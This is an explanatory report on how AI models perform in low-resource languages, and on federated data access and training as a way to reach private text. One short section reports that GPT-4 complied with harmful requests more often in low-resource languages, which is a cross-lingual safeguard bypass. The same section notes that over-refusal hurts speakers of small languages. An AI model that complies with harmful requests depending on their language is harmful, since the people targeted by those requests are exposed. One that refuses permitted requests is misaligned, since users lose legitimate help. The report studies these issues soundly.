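Open models did poorly across the cultures tested. Their accuracy was close to zero on open-ended questions about pictures when the questions were asked in an African language or aloud.

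To answer such a question, a model has to understand the words, recognise the object and supply its local name, and failing at any of these loses the point. The test therefore includes control experiments that assess language skill separately. The parallel English questions also help identify the cause of a failure. If a model names the dish when asked in English but not when asked in Hausa, the problem is its Hausa. If it fails in both languages, it has probably never learned about the dish. More Hausa text would help in the first case, but in the second only if some of that text were about food.

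### Why the scores can mislead

Translating a test from English can lower or raise a model's score. A clumsy translation can make a question impossible to answer, which lowers the score regardless of the model's ability. But translated sentences also tend to follow English word order and phrasing, and a model that learned a language largely from translated web pages may handle them better than sentences written by native speakers. Global MMLU mixes human and machine translations, so the size of either effect probably differs between its languages.

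Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. The English MMLU questions and answers have been online since 2020. A model that memorised them needs only to recognise a question in Igbo to recall the answer. Its score would then overstate what it can work out in Igbo and understate the gap with English on new questions.

Locally written tests can also be unreliable. NileAGI compared eight compact models on Swahili education questions but acknowledges that it did not check whether the questions appeared in the models' training data, so memorisation may explain part of any model's lead. One expert assigned the grade levels, and nobody else checked them. Although the project ran on credits from Cohere, which made two of the eight models, it was more independent than most and reported that both Cohere models ranked below the top two on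 every measure.

These measurements cover few languages, which is their most serious limitation. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 papers on multilingual models and on models that run on phones and laptops. Only 78 reported a definite number of languages tested, and 29 of those tested just one. AfroBench covers 64 languages, about 3% of those spoken in Africa.

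Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2022) proposed a way to include the untested languages, in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*. They give each language a performance score u between 0 and 1 and take a weighted average:

global score = sum of w_i × u_i, where w_i ∝ n_i^τ

Here n_i is the number of people who speak language i. Setting τ = 1 gives every speaker equal weight, and setting τ = 0 gives every language equal weight. Developers use a rule of the same form to decide how often a model trains on each language.

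Suppose a model scores 94% in 42 languages and gets zero for each of the other 6,958 or so, because nobody has measured it there. Its score with every language weighted equally is:

42 × 0.94 / 7,000 = 0.6%

Weighting languages by number of speakers would give a far higher figure, since the 42 include most of the world's largest languages. Scoring an untested language as zero is harsh, because a model may well have learned some of it. But the calculation is still useful because the "94% across languages" figure covers only tested languages, which are mostly the ones with the most text.

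### Whether scarce text causes the gap

Models tend to do badly on tests in languages with little text online, but speakers of these languages are also often poorer than English speakers, and some write in scripts that tokenisers handle badly. Miranda and colleagues point out that countries with many languages, such as Papua New Guinea, Nigeria and Chad, are among the least connected to the internet. Of the 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 have low or lower-middle incomes. Plotting test scores against wealth would therefore show much the same pattern as plotting them against the number of web pages.

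Blasi and colleagues found that the economic power of a language's speakers predicted how much language-technology research the language attracted better than the number of speakers did. A rich language community gets dictionaries, labelled datasets and engineers who notice when a tokeniser is broken, all of which improve a model even if the amount of text on the web stays the same.

Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2024) tried to separate some of these factors in *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* They used decision trees to find which characteristics of a language best predicted six models' scores on a test of identifying sentence topics in 204 languages. The amount of text mattered most for languages in a model's training data. Script and language family were the strongest predictors for other languages, presumably because the model could draw on a related language it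 had learned.

This supports the view that the amount of text matters, and the training experiments support it more strongly because they vary that amount and hold other factors constant. But the study used an easy task, sorting sentences by topic, and its models were far smaller than current ones. Each factor's importance might differ for a task that requires fluent writing.

The subject matter of training text also affects performance. For *Lugha-Llama* (2025), researchers used GPT-4o to translate 200 million tokens of educational English documents into Swahili. Training on the translations worked better than training on either the English originals or existing Swahili collections regarded as high-quality. The researchers conclude that low-resource languages are limited by the quality of their available text as well as the quantity.

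The comparison probably favours the translations, though, because the benchmark, IrokoBench, also consists of translated English questions, many of them on school subjects. The translated lessons used for training are very similar to these questions. Training on them would probably help less with a market trader's messages.

Some skills carry over from English. Princeton University's *Lugha-Llama*, a post about the same project, reports that adding English mathematical text improved the models' arithmetic in African languages. A low score on maths problems in Xhosa can therefore be due partly to a lack of mathematical training text, which English sources can supply.

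Training a model on the same amount of text in every language would be a cleaner test, but differences from earlier training would remain. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) adapted existing models to 20 African languages and allotted about 1.07 billion tokens to each of the larger languages. Afrikaans, with 5.3 billion tokens available, got no more than Amharic, with just under 1 billion. But the original models had already learned far more of some languages than of others.

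### Small models that beat larger ones

A model's performance in a language depends on more than the total amount of its training text. In September 2026, the South African startup Vambo AI released MORENA, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained from scratch on English, French and 12 African languages, including Shona, Hausa, Setswana and Nigerian Pidgin. Co-founder Isheanesu Misi says it models African text better than a Google model eight times its size (allAfrica, *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages*, 2026).

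The comparison uses bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of the probability given to each correct token) / (number of bytes in the text)

Lower scores are better, and measuring per byte rather than per token makes the comparison fair between models that split text into different tokens. 葉 (2026) reports in *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* that MORENA scored 1.408 bits per byte, the best of 26 models. This is equivalent to giving each correct byte a probability of about 38%.

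MORENA also needs less computation to run than Gemma 3. Gemma 3 uses 1.39 times as many tokens for the same African-language text, and the version in the comparison has eight times as many parameters. Multiplying these two ratios gives the elevenfold difference in computation that MORENA's developers cite. Training took about 22,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $40,000, excluding salaries and data.

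MORENA's developers produced these results, and no outside group appears to have repeated them. The developers chose the languages and may have tested on text that resembles their training data, which would favour MORENA over models trained elsewhere. Even in these results, Lugha-Llama's 8-billion-parameter model did better than MORENA in 4 of the 12 languages.

Predicting text well also does not ensure that a model can answer questions. The single-language models in *Goldfish* often predicted text better than much larger models but scored barely above chance on a reading test. Vambo recommends fine-tuning MORENA for a particular job rather than using it as is. More encouragingly, 葉 reports that a version adapted for conversation outperformed Lugha-Llama in the five languages both models cover, though this is again the developers' own result.

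MORENA undermines the idea that a language needs as much web text as Danish before anyone can build something useful for it. A developer who concentrates on 12 languages can use the existing text better than one who gives them little attention. This does not show that the amount of text is unimportant, because a general model may have been trained on a thousand times as much text overall but on little Shona, or on Shona too infrequently.

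Other small models show similar results on single tasks. CommonLingua is 8 megabytes, and its developers report 83% accuracy on CommonLID, more than ten points above the leading alternatives. Amini (2026), a company that works on digitising government records, released Soma-1X Lite, a 2-billion-parameter model that converts scanned documents into text. Amini reports that the model made the fewest errors of five open models across ten African languages, including Wolof and Yoruba.

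Amini announced that Soma beat Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on a general document test. For African languages, Amini compared Soma only with open models, so the announcement does not show that Soma reads Wolof documents better than the commercial models do. Soma's computing costs are about $0.22 per thousand pages, which could make it affordable to turn paper archives into training text.

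Size is a poor guide to performance even among small models. NileAGI's eight models were all in the same size band but differed sharply in Swahili performance, and NileAGI warns against choosing between them by parameter count.

### Who uses AI, and what it costs them

Weaker performance in a language could discourage its speakers from using AI. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Microsoft researchers Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect by comparing the share of people who use AI in countries where low-resource languages dominate with the share elsewhere. After they adjusted for economic and demographic differences with a weighted regression, the low-resource countries had about 20% fewer AI users than predicted.

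The 20% reduction is relative, so if a country's income and population suggested that 15% of people would use AI, the estimate implies that 12% would. This effect must be modest compared with that of internet access, since nobody who is offline can use a chatbot.

The study is the most direct evidence that language itself holds back adoption, but it compares countries at only one point in time. Countries with low-resource languages may also have fewer AI products on sale, fewer people with bank cards, or schools that teach less computing, and a regression can adjust for these differences only if they have been measured. Microsoft estimates AI use from data on its own products, which may track use more accurately in some countries than in others. A national figure also cannot show that the people not using AI are those whose language the models handle badly, since a bilingual office worker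 in Kigali might use a chatbot in English every day.

Price adds to the problem, because even with GPT-4o's improved tokeniser, a Nepali word takes 1.9 times as many tokens as an English one. Wrong answers raise the effective price further:

cost per correct answer = cost per request / share of answers that are correct

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time in English and 80% in Nepali, and a Nepali request costs 1.9 times as much. Each correct answer then costs about 2.3 times as much in Nepali (1.9 × 95 / 80). The accuracy figures are invented, but the two gaps multiply whatever the figures are, so modest gaps in quality and price can produce a large gap in the cost of a correct answer.

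Running a model on a phone avoids the charge per token and the need for an internet connection, but it requires a small model because a typical phone has 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory. Miranda and colleagues cite research showing that performance across languages rises with model size, and several studies in which compressing a model damaged its multilingual performance. People with the worst connections are therefore pushed towards small models, which are likely to perform worst in their languages. Many of them can't afford a suitable phone either. In the regions the survey covers, an entry-level smartphone costs the poorest fifth of people up to 48% of a month's income.

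### Safety in different languages

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, mostly with examples in English and other large languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests much more often in low-resource languages than in English. The model could understand the requests in those languages, but its refusal training had not carried over to them as well as its other abilities had.

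Newer models do much better in the languages that companies test. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of them overall, with minimal differences between languages, according to *Section 8*, a summary of the results. All seven languages have many millions of speakers and plenty of text, so the result is reassuring for them but does not show whether the old weakness persists in languages such as Zulu.

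Speakers of small languages can also lose out when a model refuses too many requests or gives bad advice on a subject where mistakes are dangerous. A model that misinterprets a description of symptoms might reassure someone who needs a doctor. Miranda and colleagues note that communities disagree about what a model should be allowed to say, and a rule translated from English may be too strict for some communities and too lax for others.

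### Speech, dialect and accent

For people who read little, the relevant measure is how well a system recognizes their speech. *Omnilingual ASR* reported character error rates below 10% for 78% of the more than 1,600 languages it covers.

The 10% threshold is generous, however. The character error rate is roughly the share of characters a system gets wrong, so if errors fell at random, about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵) would contain a mistake at that rate. Real errors cluster, so fewer words are affected, but a transcript at the threshold could still be hard to use for a medical note. The recordings in such tests are also often clearer than a call from a bus station.

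A single score for a language averages over its speakers just as a global score averages over languages. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, measured this in American English, which lacks neither text nor recordings. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and calculated the word error rate:

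word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

"Racial disparities in automated speech recognition" (2020) reported that commercial speech recognition systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was equally large when members of both groups said identical phrases, so grammar and vocabulary could not explain it. The researchers traced it to the part of the systems that recognises sounds, and suggested that developers had trained it on too few recordings of Black speakers. Those systems are long out of date, and current ones make fewer errors, but the study still suggests that some speakers can be underrepresented even in a language with abundant data.

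*South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that newer voice systems in South Africa have trouble with local accents as well as local languages. Many South Africans use English as a second or third language, so switching to English does not necessarily get them the service an American would receive.

Dialect can affect how a language model treats people even when the model interprets their words correctly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the people who might have made them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials.

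Low-resource languages rarely have tests that would reveal differences in performance between communities. In the Lombard part of FLORES+, about 15% of the sentences use eastern spellings. If a system handled 30% of those sentences and 90% of the others correctly, its overall score would be 81%. A developer who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect that the system was failing most of the time for speakers of eastern Lombard in Bergamo and Brescia.

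## How federated access to data works where connections are poor

Federated access lets a developer run computations on data without taking a copy of it. The data can include material that a web crawler cannot reach, such as a Lombard speaker's text messages, a radio station's tapes or a clinic's case notes. The term "federated access" covers three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Material it could reach | What leaves the holder |
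|---|---|---|
| Training on phones | Messages and notes that people type privately | Changes to a small model |
| Training at institutions | Recordings, manuscripts and case notes held by broadcasters, archives, publishers and clinics | Changes to a model that can be much larger |
| Approved queries | Statistics about data on phones or at institutions | Totals, often with noise added or small counts removed |

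Phones hold the informal writing that web corpora mostly lack. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), where they noted that the language of chat and text messages is generally very different from that of Wikipedia and other web documents. Institutions can also hold the words of people who have never been online, such as callers to a rural phone-in programme.

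### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, the training method that McMahan and colleagues proposed, repeats four steps:

1. A server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, often going through the data several times.
3. Each client sends back its updated model.
4. The server averages the results into a new shared model.

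The average weights each client by how much data it has:

w = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is client k's version of the model after training, n_k is client k's number of examples, and n is the total for all clients in the round. Suppose a radio station has 6,000 sentences, a publisher 3,000 and a clinic 1,000. After training, one of the model's parameters is 0.50 at the station, 0.20 at the publisher and −0.10 at the clinic. Its new shared value is:

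0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = 0.35

The clinic's data pulled the parameter below zero, but with a tenth of the examples it has little influence on the result.

Averaging works well only if the clients start from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to recognise handwritten digits, each on different examples. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but did better on the full training data than either model alone when they had started from the same ones. Letting clients train for longer between exchanges also cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with exchanging updates after every training step.

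### What an update can reveal

The text stays with its holder, but an update can still leak some of it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model based on word counts, where the non-zero entries in an update show exactly which words a person has typed.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. With three clients, it might look like this:

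| Client | True update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +17, +8 | 30 |
| B | 2 | −17, +30 | 15 |
| C | 4 | −8, −30 | −34 |
| Sum | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The server learns the sum, 11, but none of the three updates. If client C loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 45 instead of 7, the true sum of the other two updates, because C's masks no longer cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) solves this by having each client split its secrets into encrypted pieces and share them with the others. If a client drops out, the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2021) lists unreliable connections and limited battery life as reasons for dropping out, so removing leftover masks will be needed most where networks and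 power are worst.

Secure aggregation gives little protection in a small federation. If only two archives take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum to obtain the other's. A dishonest operator could obtain a phone user's update in much the same way by filling a round with fake clients. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes scalable defences against fake clients as an open problem.

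The finished model can also memorise things that people typed. Differential privacy limits this by capping the size of each client's update and adding random noise to the total. The guarantee is that, for any possible result:

probability with a person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

ε limits how much one person's participation can change the odds of a result, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. At ε = 1 a result can become at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) calls the first guarantee strong and the second reasonable. It reports ε values from 0.994 to 13.69 for the models in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. An ε of 13.69 is a very weak guarantee, though the real leakage may be far smaller because these are worst-case limits.

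Differential privacy also protects individuals, not groups. A model trained on messages from one district could reveal that people there often discuss a particular disease, even if it reveals nothing about any one of them. In the usual version, participants have to trust the server to add the noise. This noise also tends to obscure data from small groups first. When the participants are institutions, someone must decide whether the guarantee covers each recording, each speaker or the whole archive. A guarantee for single recordings would not fully protect a storyteller who made fifty.

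### How much data has to travel

A model with 2 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 4 gigabytes. Every client has to download and upload that much in every round.

A low-rank adapter reduces the traffic. The client leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. Most parameters are in large grids of numbers, and a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million numbers. An adapter represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, 2,048 by 10 and 10 by 2,048, which together have about 41,000 numbers, or about 1% as many.

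| | Whole model | 1% adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Data each way, per round | 4 GB | 40 MB |
| Data each way, 100 rounds | 400 GB | 4 GB |
| Upload time per round at 1 MB per second | 67 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Upload time for 100 rounds | 111 hours | 67 minutes |

McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less. The adapter figures don't include the initial download of the 4-gigabyte model, which a client needs in full before it can train an adapter.

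Adapters make the traffic manageable for an institution, but a phone still can't train a model of this size because it would have to run all 2 billion parameters. In 2024 Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at about 10 to 20 million parameters and considered billions out of reach even with adapters. At 2 bytes each, 20 million parameters take up 40 megabytes, the same as the adapter in the table, so the obstacle must be the phone's memory and computing power rather than the amount of data it has to send. Training on phones can therefore improve a keyboard's suggestions but cannot directly produce a chatbot.

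### Which phones take part

Phones normally join a training round only when they are charging, idle and on an unmetered connection such as Wi-Fi. A phone whose owner pays for mobile data and charges it for an hour at a shop may never meet all three conditions.

Most phones that qualify may still contribute nothing. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each of 3,000 rounds. Of 35.5 million available phones, 8.5 million (23.9%) contributed. The server never gave work to 20.5 million, and another 6.5 million received work but didn't finish it, for example because someone unplugged the phone. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or when few others were. Japan has good networks and reliable electricity, so the share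 of phones that contribute would probably be lower in rural Chad.

Google has since moved the training from phones to its own servers. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it to secure hardware that keeps the data hidden even from the people running it. Only programs listed in a public log can get the decryption keys. For a Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them, and interruptions rarely stopped an upload. This design suits poor connections much better because a phone has to be online only long enough to send its data once.

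The drawback is that the data leaves the phone. Google still calls this federated learning, using a broader definition that stresses the user's control over the data, but the usual definition requires data to stay with its holder. Users must also trust the secure chips, which have known weaknesses. In principle, server training removes the limit on model size, though the largest model Google had trained this way by September 2026 had 10 million parameters.

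Federated learning has reached few small languages so far. People type in more than 900 languages on Gboard (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*). In early 2024, Google Research counted "7+" languages with models trained on users' phones. Even if that number has since grown severalfold, it is still a small share of 900.

One reason may be that training on private text is only the last stage. As Xu and Zhang explain in *Synthetic and federated* (2025), Google first trains its keyboard models on web text or on imitation chat messages written by a large language model. The imitation messages improved next-word prediction by 22.8% over web text alone. For a language that large models handle poorly, the keyboard model starts out much worse, so it would have to learn more from speakers' phones, with fewer speakers to learn from.

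### Slow computers and weak networks

In *Democratizing AI in Africa*, Fabila, Campello and colleagues (2024) describe a pilot with African data that used ordinary computers as clients to train a model to sort fetal ultrasound images by body part. The clients included computers without graphics processors in Algeria, Ghana and Uganda, and a better-equipped machine in Spain. Images from Malawi were held on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, also in Spain.

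The server waited for every client before it averaged, so each round took as long as the slowest client needed. The computer with the Ghanaian images needed about 15 minutes per round and the Raspberry Pi about 27, even though the Pi made only 3 passes through its images per round and the others made 10. At those averages, the 20 rounds took about nine hours and would have taken five without the Pi. With the full 10 passes, the Pi would have needed about an hour and a half per round. A server can instead continue without the slow clients, but then people whose data is on the slowest machines contribute least.

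The federated model was nearly as accurate as one trained on all the images in one place, and it classified images from other countries much better than single-country models did. The model trained only on Ugandan images classified just 39% of the Spanish images correctly. But the test was small, with 450 original African images that were already public, and it did not cover power cuts or lost connections.

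For *Surviving the Edge*, Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues (2026) simulated federated learning clients at Carnegie Mellon University Africa in Kigali. The clients were about as powerful as the most basic Raspberry Pi, and the researchers made the network steadily worse until training with Flower, a widely used federated learning program, broke down.

| | Typical in rural Africa | Effect on training |
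|---|---|---|
| Network delay | 0.5 to 3 seconds | Slower up to 5 seconds, impossible beyond that |
| Lost data packets | 10% to 30% | No effect below 30%, much slower from 30% to 50%, impossible above 50% |

Typical rural conditions fall within the range the software tolerated. When the researchers configured it to accept rounds with only a tenth of clients, it also kept training with up to 90% of them failing, though training then took 23% longer. Standard network settings caused part of the trouble with long delays, because they do not suit federated clients, which exchange data in a short burst and then stop communicating while they train. Adjusting three of those settings shortened training at many of the delays tested.

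These results are encouraging only for small models. Ten clients together exchanged about 3 megabytes per round, or 0.3 megabytes each, and the 40-megabyte adapter is more than 130 times the size of one client's share. The researchers also appear to have tested one fault at a time, whereas a rural client may have long delays, lost packets and a power cut at the same time. If a storm cuts off one district, the training loses all the clients there at once, along with their dialect.

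### Training at institutions

An institution can run bigger models than a phone can, and it can leave a computer plugged in and connected overnight, which removes many of the difficulties with phones. In *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters across separate sites, each of which needed one to eight graphics processors. They report results competitive with ordinary training, with much less communication, and found that sites training larger models could exchange updates less often.

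Sani and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that data-rich institutions could take part whatever their connectivity and computing resources. A 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter is 14 gigabytes, which takes almost four hours to upload at 1 megabyte per second. That may be acceptable for a site that sends one update a night, but few community radio stations own a suitable graphics processor. Sani and colleagues suggest that data holders team up with trusted partners that have the hardware. A station would then have to share its recordings after all, though only with one partner of its choosing.

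Getting permission is often the harder part. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026), by Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, describes a system linking sites in Britain and Thailand. Each site's committee approves or rejects every project, and the software sends jobs only to sites that have approved them. Images and individual records never leave the site. Each site's computer contacts the central one to collect tasks, so a hospital doesn't need to open its firewall, and a site that has been offline could presumably collect its task when the connection returns. The demonstration used artificial chest X-rays and so avoided formal ethics review, which is usually one of the slower steps.

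*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system installed at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. It checks permissions while training runs, so a site whose ethics approval expires halfway through stops contributing. The installation showed that the controls worked across borders, but the researchers measured accuracy separately, in a simulation using blood tests from another study's 25 centres. They cite reviews in which only about 5% of studies of federated learning in healthcare involved real deployments.

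Medicine also offers the best evidence on how much federation reduces accuracy. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review of 160 articles in which pooling the data usually gave better accuracy than federation, but by a median of only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points where both methods were good enough for clinical use. Federated models usually beat those trained at a single site, with median gains of 7.6 to 27 points where the single-site model was not good enough for clinical use. For an archive that cannot legally share its data, the relevant comparison is therefore between federation and working alone. These effects may differ in size for language, where two sites may not even share an alphabet.

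### Sending questions to the data

Approved queries put the least load on a weak connection, because the holder receives a short program and returns a table of results. *Best Practices to Design, Plan, and Execute Large-Scale Federated Analyses*, which draws on a study of 52 health databases, explains that the same program can run at every site if the sites first convert their data to a common format.

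That conversion takes most of the effort. *From fragmentation to federation* (Kanyike, Nanungi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at the Joint Clinical Research Centre in Uganda, where the database had 1,894 fields and no standard medical codes. Local staff and outside specialists spent more than 100 hours matching its terms to standard ones. After that, the centre ran its partners' programs itself, reviewed the results, and released only totals, with counts below five suppressed. The conversion covered the records of 48,748 patients but left out some non-standard free text, the part of a medical record that would most interest a language developer.

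A query can produce a useful list of words without releasing any sentences. Van Overveldt and Ramage describe how Google looks for words missing from Gboard's dictionaries. Phones upload candidate words in encrypted form, and secure servers count them, add noise to the counts and release only the words whose counts pass a threshold. This method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while an older method took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. The threshold keeps private words secret, but it will also hide genuine words that only a few people type.

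Queries could also test how representative a web corpus is. For example, a developer could compare how often people mix English into public posts with how often they do so in private messages, without anyone reading the messages. Speakers without phones would still be missing from the comparison.

### Whether the world's unused data is language

The most ambitious case for federated access is that AI is limited by access to data rather than by a shortage of it. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm (2025) put the largest known training set at about 180 terabytes and the world's digitised data at about 180 zettabytes, which is a billion times as much, not the million in the title. They argue that owners withhold data because they lose control of any copy they hand over, and the buyer can become a competitor.

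The proposed remedy is attribution-based control, which requires that data owners can decide which of an AI system's predictions their data supports, and that users can decide which sources contribute to the answers they get. Owners could then charge each time their data is used, much as musicians earn royalties. Federated averaging does not meet these conditions because it blends everyone's contributions into one set of parameters, so an owner, such as an archive, cannot withdraw its share afterwards.

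Size in zettabytes is a poor measure of how much language is available, because the private data Trask and Strahm describe includes financial transactions, sensor readings and supply-chain records. Text also takes up very little storage. At about 5 bytes per token, 400 million tokens take up as much space as a 2-gigabyte film.

OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, which makes the same case, estimates that people produce about 55 quadrillion tokens of text a year, roughly 3,500 times the largest training sets. At 5 bytes per token, that is 275 petabytes, or 0.00015% of 180 zettabytes. Counting only text reduces the advantage from a millionfold to a few thousandfold. Even this looks too high, because it implies nearly 19,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, far more than people type.

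The same paper gives a figure of 1,850 trillion tokens a day for email and instant messages, twelve times its own daily total for all text. That number makes more sense as the total people have stored than as one day's output, and it would still be about 90 times the size of a 20-trillion-token training set.

These totals cover all languages, and the share in low-resource languages is unknown. If private messages had the same language mix as Common Crawl, about 1 trillion of the 1,850 trillion tokens (0.057%) would be in African languages, more than fifty times the size of the AfirkaLLM corpus. The true share could well be higher, since people often chat in languages they seldom publish in. But most of this text would be in a few large languages such as Swahili, and owners would release only part of it. The argument for access is therefore quite strong for a language with millions of phone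 users and weak for a small one like Dahalo.

Attribution-based control poses another problem for small languages. OpenMined proposes splitting a model into a shared part, which holds common patterns such as grammar, and separate parts for facts that belong to particular sources. Owners would control only the separate parts because, OpenMined reasons, nobody owns English grammar. But grammar and everyday vocabulary are much of what a model needs from a small language's archive, and the archive would not control them once they were in the shared part. OpenMined also acknowledges that nobody has yet confirmed that a model can be divided this way and recombined efficiently.

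### What federation cannot reach

Federation helps when data is already digital and its holders are unwilling or unable to share it. It does not digitize letters that exist only on paper or produce text in languages that are only spoken.

Federation does not connect anyone to the internet, so training on people's phones works least well in the linguistically diverse but poorly connected countries that Miranda and colleagues describe. Institutions can partly make up for this, because a broadcaster's archive may contain thousands of hours of speech from people who have never owned a phone. But somebody has to find the tapes, digitize them and transcribe at least some of them. A station that has paid for all that may have little reason to choose federation over licensing the recordings.

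## What experiments with federated training across languages have found

When clients hold text in different languages, their data may have almost no words in common, which makes their updates hard to combine. Researchers have studied this mostly by splitting existing datasets among simulated clients. They then compare the federated model with one trained on the pooled data and with models that clients train alone. Federated training nearly always improves on the model it starts from, but a client with thousands of its own examples has often done at least as well by training alone.

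### Client drift

When clients train a shared model separately on different data, their versions tend to diverge, which is called client drift. The server averages these versions, but the average may not work well for any client.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one parameter w works best at 0 for a Basque client and at 1 for a Spanish client of the same size. Suppose also that errors grow faster for the Spanish client as w moves away from its best value:

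total error = w² + 9(w − 1)²

The best compromise is w = 0.9, where the total error is 0.9. If both clients train to their own best values, 0 and 1, the server averages them to 0.5, where the total error is 2.5. More rounds don't help, because each one ends at 0.5 again. If the clients instead exchange updates after every small step, the average moves towards 0.9.

Frequent exchanges therefore limit drift, but they are what a slow connection handles worst. FedProx, a common remedy, keeps the long stretches of local training and adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model:

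client's objective = error on its own data + (μ/2) × (distance from the shared model)²

A larger μ keeps the clients closer together, at the cost of learning less from each client's text in a round.

### Starting from a trained model

*Pretrained Models for Multilingual Federated Learning* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiments on how a mix of languages affects federated learning. They used European Parliament transcripts (Europarl) in eight languages and United Nations documents in six. In one arrangement each client had a random mixture of languages, and in another each had only one. The scores below are perplexities (roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between), so lower is better.

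| Starting point | Training | Europarl | UN documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | Pooled | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Random parameters | Federated, mixed clients | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| Random parameters | Federated, one language each | 21.6 | 10.8 |
| Pretrained model | None | 26.9 | 16.2 |
| Pretrained model | Pooled | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Pretrained model | Federated, mixed clients | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Pretrained model | Federated, one language each | 5.4 | 4.9 |

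Splitting the languages among clients hurt performance badly when the model started from random parameters, but very little when it started from a pretrained multilingual model. This is probably because the pretrained model already handles all the languages fairly well, so each client needs to change it less.

The federated model's apparent advantage over the pooled model on Europarl (5.4 against 6.7) is probably an accident. The pooled model scored 13.9 in Spanish, worse than the 8.3 it reached when training started from random parameters, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. Its English score was also poor. Across the other six languages, the two models score nearly the same, at about 4.6 for pooled and 4.7 for federated.

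Results on other tasks were also close. With one language per client, the pretrained model sorted news articles by topic with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for pooling, and translated slightly better than the pooled model.

Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the languages they tested are generally higher-resource, but they expect the findings to hold wherever the pretrained model is effective in the target language. That condition is demanding, because a model pretrained on very little Kamtapuri starts closer to a randomly initialized model, the case where federation did worst.

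### Eight European languages and one small model

*Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, March 2026) reports the most useful experiment for a community considering federation. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model that already covered 35 European languages to follow instructions in eight of them. Each of the eight clients had 48,960 examples and exchanged only low-rank adapters.

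At first, each client's data was in a single language. The researchers then swapped examples between clients in stages, until only 15% of each client's data was in its main language and the rest was spread across the other seven. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the scored answer.

| Training | Mean of eight languages | English | Basque |
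|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.307 | 0.080 |
| Federated, one language per client | 0.203 | 0.330 | 0.110 |
| Federated, 50% in the main language | 0.217 | 0.339 | 0.121 |
| Federated, 15% in the main language | 0.221 | 0.341 | 0.127 |
| Each language alone | 0.232 | 0.351 | 0.143 |
| Pooled | 0.237 | 0.353 | 0.147 |

The "each language alone" mean covers eight models, each trained and tested on one language. These models beat every federated version in all eight languages. The Basque model came within 0.004 of the model trained on pooled data.

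Sant and colleagues give a comparison more favourable to federation, reporting that it beat the average single-language model for high-, mid- and low-resource languages alike. But that average includes models tested on languages they weren't trained on, such as the German model in Basque, and those scores matter little to a Basque speaker. In the low-resource group (Serbian, Croatian and Basque), single-language models averaged 0.187 on their own languages, and the best federated model averaged 0.173.

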